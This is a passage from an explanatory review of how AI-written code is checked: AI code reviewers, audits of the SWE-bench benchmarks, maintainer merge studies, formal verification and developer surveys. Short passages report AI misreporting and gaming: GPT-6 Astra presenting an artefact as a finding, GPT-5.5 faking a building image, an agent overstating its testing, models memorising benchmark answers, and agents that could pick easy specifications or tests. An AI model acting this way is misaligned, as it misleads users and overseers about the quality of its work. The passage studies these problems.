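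P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

Here P is the probability that a comment is correct or incorrect, and each C is a cost. Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5 minutes. A comment is worth making only if it has at least a 23% chance of being correct. If the reviewer estimates a 20% chance that the leap-day bug in version A is real, it should leave no comment, and the engineer sees a clean review.

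A clean review is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it looks, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may come to treat it as a guarantee. For training, by contrast, they recommend that a reviewer catch as many errors as possible, even if it raises more false alarms.

### Whether people still need to review code

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that companies should stop requiring people to review most code. He says human reviewers mainly comment on style and small improvements, and seldom find deep errors in logic. When an agent writes hundreds of lines, people tend to approve them because they look right and the tests pass. Agents also write code faster than people can read it, so mandatory review either holds up the work or becomes a formality. He would let a separate agent review most changes and keep human approval for risky ones, new designs and regulated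 code.

The experiments support part of this argument, but Monperrus goes too far in saying that human review of AI code provides no genuine assurance. Review is slow, taking 50 minutes for a short program in the CriticGPT study, and the contractors missed many bugs that models caught. Even after training, the students approved almost half of the wrong programs. But they rejected the rest, and the developers in the study by Liu and colleagues usually recognised the correct program.

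His argument also depends on AI reviewers being reliable, and his paper has no new data on that. Much of his evidence is that agents now solve most problems on SWE-bench, but solving a problem is a different task from noticing a mistake in someone else's solution.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested the second task more directly. They gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and a later check of the labels. The models could read the codebase and run their own tests. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before answering.

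| Model | False positive rate, low effort | False positive rate, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all models and settings, the reviewers approved 290 of 495 wrong submissions (59%) and rejected 27 of 315 correct ones. Shen and colleagues estimate that one in six Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests is wrong. At that rate, by the formula for approvals given earlier, keeping only the approved patches would raise the share of correct ones from 83% to 89%. Opus reviews cost about nine cents each, so even this small gain may be worth paying for, but it isn't enough to justify removing every other check.

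These rates may make the reviewers look worse than they are. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked. Excluding those patches removes the evidence that more effort helps, though it leaves only 23 wrong patches to compare. The patches were also unusually hard to judge because they had already passed one set of tests. No human engineers reviewed them, so we can't tell from this study whether people would have done better. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports the opposite error, with models too often rejecting code that meets its requirements, so which error is more common evidently depends on the task and the instructions.

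The writer and reviewer may also share blind spots. A model that overlooked leap days when it wrote version A may overlook them again when it reviews version A. Monperrus accepts that this can happen with security flaws and suggests using specialised security models to find them. For missed defects in general, he suggests requiring several different agents to agree. This helps only to the extent that the agents make different errors, and the nine language-model judges described earlier counted for only about as much as two independent ones.

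For the same reason, a fairly unreliable human reviewer can help more than a second AI reviewer. If an AI reviewer approves 45% of wrong patches, adding another that misses the same bugs leaves the figure at 45%. Adding a person who approves half of the wrong patches, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, cuts it to about 23%.

Nobody has measured well how far human and AI errors overlap on code. The CriticGPT experiments can't answer this, because people had either inserted or already noticed every bug in the two main test sets. OpenAI's later tests have a similar limit, since they use issues that people had already confirmed. The AI reviewer in those tests found a larger share of the known issues in human-written code than in code by Codex, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer. Shared blind spots could explain this, but so could a difference in how hard the bugs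 were. Trębacz and colleagues note that engineers act on the reviewer's comments almost as often for Codex's code (46%) as for people's (53%), and conclude that it remains similarly effective. But those figures cover only the comments it made, not the bugs it missed.

A better experiment would give engineers and AI reviewers the same programs, independently found to be wrong, and record which ones each approved. It should also vary whether the engineers see the AI's comments before or after judging the code themselves. If Tufano and colleagues are right about how an automatic review directs attention, engineers who read it first will tend to miss the same errors it does, and much of the benefit of a second reviewer will be lost.

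Until someone runs that experiment, Monperrus's plan to have people review only risky changes has a practical weakness, because someone or something has to recognise which changes are risky, and version A looks like a routine one-line fix. A team could partly make up for this by having engineers review a random sample of the changes its AI reviewer has approved, without telling them the AI's verdict. That would take far less time than reviewing everything and would give the team a minimum estimate of how many bugs are getting through.

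## Checking benchmarks and tests against expert review

Many of the experiments above used tests to decide which code was correct. For example, researchers scored both the OpenHands critic and the *SWE-RM* reward model on SWE-bench Verified, so faults in that benchmark's tests affect both sets of results. Several organisations have asked experienced engineers to look for such faults. What the engineers found and missed also gives some idea of how reliable their reviews are.

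### How a bug report becomes a graded task

SWE-bench appeared in 2023 and takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how each problem works:

1. The benchmark's creators take an issue, such as a bug report, that a project has already resolved on GitHub, along with the pull request that resolved it.
2. They separate the human-written fix, which becomes the reference patch, from the tests that came with it.
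3. An agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It doesn't see the tests.
4. The automated grader applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of tests. One group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the patch resolves the issue. The other group passed both before and after, so it checks whether the patch has broken anything else.
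5. The patch counts as correct only if every test passes.

If the renewal bug were a SWE-bench problem, the agent would get the customer's complaint and the code that adds 365 days. The benchmark would grade the agent's code with the tests the engineer wrote for the original fix. If the engineer forgot to test leap days, version A would pass every test.

Tests can also reject correct code, because their author usually wrote them to check one particular fix. In one problem from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reports that an option called "copy" has no effect. An agent might reasonably make the option work, but the maintainers had decided to retire it. The test passes only if the code gives a warning with the exact wording they settled on in a pull request discussion that the agent never sees.

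### Three reviewers for every problem

To remove problems like this, OpenAI worked with 93 software developers, who examined 1,699 of the SWE-bench problems. The developers knew Python but not necessarily the projects, and each had to pass an entry test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how underspecified its description was and how likely its tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed any problem that received a 2 or 3 from any of them.

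For 38.3% of the problems, at least one developer objected to the description, and for 61.1%, at least one objected to the tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the problems and published 500 of the remaining 539 or so as SWE-bench Verified. The best score by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had fewer hard problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, which suggests that many of the discarded problems were unfair.

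Giving every reviewer a veto discards many good problems. If each of three developers wrongly objects to 20% of the good ones, independently of the others, only 51% remain. OpenAI accepted this loss to be more confident in the problems it kept.

However, developers rated only whether the tests would reject good solutions, and had no rating for whether the tests would accept bad ones. They could mention that problem in a comment box for other major issues. The screening was therefore poorly suited to finding tests like the ones version A passes. That may partly explain why Shen and colleagues later estimated that one in six Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests is wrong.

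### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models were responsible for the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

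In 49 of these, the tests required specific implementation details. One test for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description. A working solution that gives the function another name fails immediately. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description. For example, a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the agent receives the description of only one. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

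The 138 problems were not a random sample. Models often failed them, and an unfair test is one reason to fail, so we can't conclude that 59.4% of the whole benchmark is faulty. But even if the other 362 problems are all sound, 82 of the 500 (16.4%) are faulty. An agent that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

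Three developers reviewed each of the 82 problems in 2024 and kept it, though any one of them could have removed it. If 16.4% of the 539 surviving problems were faulty, the panels missed about 88 faulty problems. Even if all of the roughly 1,160 discarded problems were faulty too, they missed about 88 out of 1,248, or 7%. If developers miss faults independently, each one must have missed at least about 41%, since 0.41 cubed is about 0.07. If they tend to overlook the same faults, each could have missed fewer. Faults were also easier to find in the later audit, because it looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing.

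Starting from failures mostly kept problems with weak tests out of the sample, though, because those tests pass wrong code. The 16.4% therefore largely reflects tests that reject correct code, and it is of little use for estimating the grader's false positive rate.

OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was that models had been trained on the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. Given only a problem's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and the reference patch, including the line numbers. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning included knowledge of the parameter from a later version of Django.

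If a model has memorised a benchmark's fixes, its score is a poor guide to how it would handle an employer's private codebase, where it has no fix to remember. A pass is still equally good evidence that the particular patch works, because a memorised fix is usually correct code.

Other experts had been more optimistic about the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, but the page also gives an earlier estimate that only 5–10% of the problems had errors. OpenAI's minimum is well above that range.

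### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, experts had rewritten the task descriptions and added a list of requirements so that an agent would know what the code should do without being told how to write it. People had also checked that the tests were relevant and gave stable results.

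Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by reading the codebase and running tests, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, forming their own view from the description, the tests and the reference patch before looking at the filter's analysis.

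The engineers judged 249 tasks broken (34.1% of the benchmark), and the agent-assisted review judged 200 broken (27.4%). No engineers reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so there may be more. OpenAI sorts the faults into four types, which affect scores in different directions:

| Fault | How it might look in the renewal task | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests call a function by a name the agent couldn't know | Too low |
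| Underspecified prompt | The tests expect 28 February, but neither the request nor the codebase mentions that rule | Too low |
| Misleading prompt | The request says 1 March, but the tests expect 28 February | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | No test uses 29 February, so version A passes | Too high |

Wrongly rejected and wrongly approved patches can offset each other in a benchmark score. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 60 are correct. If unfair tests reject 12 of the correct patches and weak tests approve 10 of the wrong ones, the agent scores 58%, close to its true rate of 60%, although 22 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. In training, these errors don't cancel out, because the model loses reward for 12 correct patches and gains it for 10 wrong ones.

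The engineers and the agents differed most over low-coverage tests, which let wrong code pass. Engineers named these as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent-assisted review did so in only 4.1%. One possible reason is that reviewers can spot an unfair test when sensible solutions fail it, but can find a weak test only by thinking of a case that nobody tested. The engineers may have been better at this, or more willing to call a test inadequate. OpenAI describes the agents' labels as conservative, but it had no independent way to tell which group was right.

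The LessWrong post *swe bench pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the full set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. OpenAI's estimate is higher partly because it includes tasks with weak tests, which can still be solved. Without the tasks whose main fault was low test coverage, OpenAI's figures fall to about 25% for the engineers and 23% for the agents, so the two audits may disagree less than they seem to.

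Even fair tests are unreliable if the agent can find the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Epoch AI prevents such copying on SWE-bench Verified by deleting the later history before it runs the benchmark.

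### What maintainers would merge

In a study it published in March 2026, METR had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review patches that had passed an automated grader. Two maintained scikit-learn, one maintained Sphinx, a documentation tool, and one maintained pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, covering 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. METR didn't tell them which pull requests came from an AI, but it did tell them that the patches had passed the grader, because the maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual checks.

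The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human-written reference patches, all of which the projects had in fact merged years earlier. They accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this as the best score one could expect from such noisy reviewers and divides each model's merge rate by it. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is:

34% / 68% = 50%

On average, merge rates were about 35 percentage points below the automated grader's scores before this adjustment and still about 24 points below after it.

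Dividing the merge rate by the baseline gives the true share of good patches if maintainers refuse 32% of good patches by chance and never accept a bad one. If they also accept 10% of bad ones, a merge rate of 34% corresponds to only 41% good patches, since 0.41 × 0.68 + 0.59 × 0.10 is about 0.34. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 reviews. Its sampling error is about 13 points either way, so the adjusted rate in the example could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. This uncertainty is too small to eliminate the overall gap, but it makes the gap's exact size less certain than METR's standard error of 2.7 points implies.

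The maintainers rated 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so about half of the human patches they rejected seem to have been near misses. METR therefore tried counting any AI patch that reached 80% as a success. The results hardly changed, so fussiness over final details can't explain most of the gap.

The gap also differed between projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. METR recruited only one or two maintainers per project, so there is no way to tell whether agents write worse code for pytest or were reviewed more strictly there.

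METR also has weak evidence that the gap is growing. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's scores (standard error 5.5), a difference that is not statistically significant by the usual standard. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a trend.

The models tested are old by now, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR notes that later models might do better and that better prompting might fix many of the problems. The study is good evidence that, for those agents, passing SWE-bench's tests was quite different from satisfying a maintainer. This fits the earlier finding that critics trained only on benchmark results couldn't predict what OpenHands users would merge. The study doesn't show how large the difference is for today's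 models.

### How often maintainers accept code that fails tests

As a side check, the maintainers in METR's study also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the automated grader, covering 27 problems, and disagreed with the grader on only one problem. METR used this to check that the grader rarely rejects valid patches. If the tests were right, the maintainers also approved wrong code on only one problem in 27, or 3.7%.

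That would make a maintainer's approval much better evidence than the approvals discussed so far. With 68% of good patches approved and 3.7% of bad ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by about 18, compared with at most 3.4 for the students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. But the sample is tiny, so the real share of bad patches approved could plausibly be as high as 19%, and an approval would then multiply the odds by only 3.6. METR also didn't choose these patches at random, and code that fails a project's own tests is probably easier to reject than code like version A, which passes them.

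METR's conclusion about the grader is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, which found unfair tests in at least 15% of the benchmark, even excluding the miscellaneous faults. This may be partly because maintainers reject much acceptable code. If they reject a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged, they will also reject some correct AI patches that failed an unfair test. METR would then count the grader's rejections of those patches as correct, even though the grader and the maintainers were both wrong.

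### Refusals for style and refusals for wrong behaviour

METR asked the maintainers for their main reason whenever they rejected a patch. Some patches didn't fix the issue or had bugs, some broke other parts of the code, and some worked but were too long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons suggest that the tests had approved wrong code. METR reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader much more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more basic faults in its passing patches. It also reports that the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, and that GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

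Some patches in the quality group may also be incorrect. Each refusal has one main reason, and a maintainer who has already decided to reject a messy patch has little incentive to keep looking for bugs. Maintainers who couldn't run the tests will also have missed some faults. The share of refusals for wrong behaviour is therefore better read as a minimum for the share of refused patches that had faults.

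The distinction matters if a company trains on merge decisions. Suppose one maintainer rejects version B of the renewal fix because it should use the project's existing date functions, and another accepts version A without considering leap days, which make it crash. Training on the two decisions alone would favour version A. If the record includes the reason for the rejection, the company can at least keep the style complaint out of the correctness score.

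FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, uses a similar distinction in its scoring. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers listed the faults that would stop them from merging a patch and wrote a weighted rubric for everything else. A patch with any blocking fault scores 0, however well it does on the rubric. But a blocking fault isn't always wrong behaviour, because maintainers can refuse to merge a patch for other reasons.

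Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. This is plausible given the effort involved, though Cognition stands to gain from the comparison. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria. The highest scores were 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra, so recent models still fall well short of what these maintainers want.

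### Grading finished work by hand

Epoch AI went further and dropped automatic grading. It gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its staff graded the results against the criteria they would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average. They stress that this is still a failure, because somebody would have to find and fix every remaining mistake before Epoch could use the work.

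In one of those mistakes, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of the tested models' answers in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A test that checked whether the program ran and produced a results file would have passed, but someone grading by hand who knew how such experiments work could see that the result was an artefact of the limit.

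In November, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The models do better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work, so these results probably understate how good they are at programming. The standard also comes from a single organisation, and METR's maintainers show how much such standards can vary.

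An AI judge was tried as a replacement for expensive hand grading on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on 240 paid freelance projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the judge put the models in the right order but gave GPT-5.5 a success rate almost three times as high as the human evaluators did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model remained flawed. The judge would have had to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it to notice this. Most of these projects don't involve code, but a reviewer who reads an agent's summary without running the program can miss flaws in the same way.

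### Machine-checked proofs

A test tries particular inputs, and an engineer reviewing code thinks through particular cases, but formal verification can cover every case. Someone writes a specification, which states precisely what the code should do, and someone (now often an AI) writes a mathematical proof that the code always meets it. A separate program checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it.

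Formally verifying software used to take experts years, but AI has made it much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude, working with the verification company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). No engineer could review that much text, but no one needs to, because a proof checker verifies it.

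According to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a РБК-Украина news report on the project, Claude turned the existing tests into specifications, then proved that 239 entry points (the places where a test feeds data into a library) would not crash under stated conditions. When it found a bug, it fixed the code and wrote a new proof. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary testing had missed some of these bugs for years, and a person skimming the code would probably have missed them too.

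A proof guarantees only the properties in its specification, and only under its assumptions. Anthropic's proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for one type of processor and running in a simplified model of Linux. A proof that a library won't crash also doesn't show that it computes the right answer.

The renewal fix shows how much depends on the property someone chooses. A natural one to start with is:

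for every valid start date d, renew(d) returns a valid date

Version A violates this property when d is 29 February 2024, so any attempt to prove the property would fail and expose the bug, even if nobody had thought of leap days. That is an advantage over both tests and reviewers. But the original code, which adds 365 days, satisfies the property because it always returns a valid date, though sometimes the wrong one. A proof could therefore have certified the code the customer complained about.

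A stricter specification could require the same day and month in the following year. No program can satisfy that for customers billed on 29 February, so the proof would fail and someone would have to decide when to bill them next. The company's billing rules require 28 February. If the engineer writes 1 March in the specification by mistake, the checker will accept a proof that the code meets the specification, even though the code bills those customers on the wrong day.

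Specialists make the same point about larger systems. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss how the head of Anthropic's Claude Code asked a model to formalise some of the company's software and got 16 pull requests fixing real bugs. They call this an excellent way to find bugs, but argue that it doesn't establish that the code is correct, because the hard part is now choosing the specification and assumptions rather than writing proofs. They work for a company that sells verification services, but people with less at stake agree. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technique but warns that formally verified systems can have bugs. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, adds that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program.

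A checked proof would make an unusually good training reward, since a program that violates its specification can't earn it. However, the developer would have to keep the agent from controlling the specification. An agent that writes its own specification could learn to choose properties that are easy to prove, much as one that writes its own tests can leave out the difficult cases. An engineer would therefore still have to approve the specification, and could forget about leap days there as easily as in the code.

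## What developers report, and what records of their work show

Companies also ask developers what they think of coding assistants, through surveys, star ratings and votes. The answers cover speed, convenience and style as well as correctness, and they can be wrong even about something developers experience every day, such as whether a tool saves them time.

### Time saved, believed and measured

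*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. The 16 participants were open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, mostly bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any changes after review.

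Becker and colleagues defined the effect of AI as:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Choosing the tasks before the coin flip makes the comparison fair. Some earlier studies counted lines of code or pull requests, which can rise simply because AI writes longer code or developers split their work into smaller pieces.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, after adjustment for how long the developers expected each task to take, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts a cut of 38%.

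A task that would take 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, on average. A developer who believed AI had cut the time by 20% would have thought the task would take about 149 minutes without it.

The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a good idea of which tasks would take longer. But they misjudged how long a task would have taken without AI, which they never saw.

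They were also much more critical of individual suggestions than of the tool as a whole. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most said they made major changes to its code. A developer's enthusiasm for an assistant is therefore a poor guide to how often they accept its suggestions, and an even worse guide to whether its code is correct.

### Why the 2025 figure is out of date

The slowdown occurred with early-2025 tools on large, mature projects that the developers knew extremely well. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a new experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

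Both intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks the estimates probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

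Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would then save 4 of the 20 hours, or 20%. The experiment will show no saving if the developer leaves those four tasks out.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some participants didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and those who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR believes AI was probably speeding these developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. The 19% slowdown is therefore no guide to current tools, though the trial is good evidence that developers can be confidently wrong about whether a tool helps them.

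In a more recent survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April 2026, the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast (METR, 2026). Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was asked. The difference would make sense if people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an extra dashboard.

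METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the medians may not be typical of developers.

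Estimates based on detailed records can have the same problem. METR (2026) also estimated time savings from 5,305 transcripts of its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, which gave time savings factors of 1.5 to 13 for the seven people involved. The time without AI was still a guess, and METR treats the results as a soft upper bound.

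### Public votes on code

Some researchers ask developers to compare models without telling them which model wrote what. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Copilot Arena* with a free extension for the code editor VS Code. As a programmer works, the extension shows two completions by different models, one above the other. Accepting one counts as a vote for the model that wrote it. The extension randomises the order and waits until both completions are ready, so a faster model gets no advantage.

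In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The extension made over 4.5 million suggestions in that time, about 390 for every vote. Users see the code in the file they are working on, so they know what they need. But they vote before they can run it, and the median vote took 7 seconds. The developers in the study by Liu and colleagues took 7.8 minutes per pair, though they were comparing whole programs, whereas completions are often short.

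Chi and colleagues compared their ranking of the models with rankings from other sources using a correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Votes on coding questions in Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots | 0.62 |
| All votes in Chatbot Arena | 0.48 |
| Three automatically graded benchmarks | −0.15 to 0.10 |

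The votes agreed more closely with other votes than with automatic grading. But each comparison covers at most ten models, so a measured correlation of 0.1 could plausibly come from a true correlation of 0.6. Chi and colleagues reasonably attribute the disagreement between votes and automatic grading to the difference between real programming and the benchmarks' tasks. Some of the disagreement could also come from code that looks right to a developer after seven seconds but fails its tests.

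*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that sends a request to two anonymous models, runs both programs, and shows voters the results side by side. Voters can click through a web page or play a game, and they can edit the code and run it again. They then choose a winner, a tie or "both bad".

Zhuo and colleagues collected about 14,000 conversations from more than 500 internet addresses. They also recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience, most of whom had used Python for at least three years. They kept 4,731 votes, all from conversations in which the code had run and the user had sent at least two messages.

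Running the code is an improvement, especially for the web pages, games and diagrams that make up much of the data, because a broken page is usually obvious. It helps less with rare cases. A voter who ran version A of the renewal fix on today's date would see the right answer, and would see the crash only if they thought to try 29 February. The ranking also treats "both bad" as a tie, so it gives two broken programs the same credit as two equally good ones.

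Zhuo and colleagues asked language models to judge the same pairs to test how well they could predict these votes. GPT-4o matched the voters 54.6% of the time from the code alone and 63.8% when it also saw the results of running the code, as the voters had. Most other models improved too, though one fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. These figures measure agreement with the voters, so they don't show whether the votes were right.

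### Star ratings for agents

For *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) asked users of the OpenHands agent for a rating of one to five stars each time the agent stopped work. Their data covers more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users. Users rated about 5% of sessions, and the average rating was 4.07.

The request for a rating appears directly below the agent's summary of its work. In the example that Chen and colleagues show, the agent has just said that it tested everything thoroughly and that the system is ready for production. A user who then gives five stars may be rating the summary. The user, like the judge in the analysis by Lang and colleagues, sees only part of what happened.

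Ratings were only weakly correlated (0.117) with whether the agent pushed code to the shared repository, which accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in ratings. But low ratings often had a concrete cause. In a sample of 20 low-rated sessions, Chen and colleagues found repeated problems, such as failed tests and missing dependencies, which users had tried to fix over several messages.

With so few ratings, small differences between agents are hard to detect. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict the missing ratings from features of the session, such as the user's tone, and estimated average satisfaction as:

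average real rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

The weight λ depends on how good the model's predictions are. If the predictions are uniformly too high, the error cancels out in the subtraction. The method made the confidence intervals about 40% narrower. It assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike, which is only roughly true, since people who gave ratings sent more messages.

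Users rated GPT-5 about 8% lower than Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 scored higher on six of the seven coding benchmarks that Chen and colleagues checked. Ratings and benchmark scores differed most for writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 was 19 points ahead on the benchmark and about 18% behind in users' ratings. Some of these comparisons involve as few as 35 ratings, so the results for particular kinds of task are uncertain.

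Sessions with GPT-5 also had 32% fewer user messages. Chen and colleagues think that users were giving up rather than needing less help, partly because the agent also pushed code less often. Like the signals that Cursor collects from its users, a drop in messages can indicate either success or failure.

### How experienced developers check an agent's work

A developer's approval of code is easier to interpret when we know what they did before giving it. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) studied this between August and October 2025 in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. The title refers to "vibe coding", which means trusting an AI's code without reviewing it carefully. They watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each, on tasks the developers chose, and then interviewed them. They also emailed 4,141 people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and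 analysed 99 replies from developers with at least three years' professional experience.

All 13 developers in the study kept some control over the code, but they checked it in different ways. Nine worked in their own area of expertise and carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three worked on something unfamiliar. They didn't always read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and the program's output sceptically, and two refused to let the agent install extra software. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the existing program.

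An approval from one of the nine means that someone who knew the subject had read the code, while an approval from one of the three may mean only that the program seemed to work when they tried it. If a company records both simply as accepted edits, they will count as equally good evidence in training.

In the survey, developers said they changed the agent's code about half the time, and 67 of the 99 named a quality such as correctness or readability as a priority. They rated their enjoyment of working with agents at 5.1 out of 6 on average. But Huang and colleagues looked for AI enthusiasts, and people may review code more carefully while a researcher is watching. The study didn't measure how many bugs the developers missed.

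In their position paper, Wang and colleagues cite a broader survey in which nearly half of the developers who use AI tools don't trust the output, and two-thirds say that half-finished solutions leave them with more debugging. In another survey, less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains and the most trouble reviewing an agent's code. If that is right, many of the developers happiest with an assistant are badly placed to notice its mistakes.

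### What happens to code review when firms adopt agents

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used work records instead of opinions. Their data comes from Jellyfish, a company that helps firms track their engineering teams, and covers about 300 million events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The events include code changes, reviews and progress on planned tasks.

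Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes over the same period at firms that hadn't yet done so. This is a difference-in-differences design. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the average review goes from 10 hours to 14 at firms that adopt an agent, and from 10 hours to 11 at the others. The estimated effect is:

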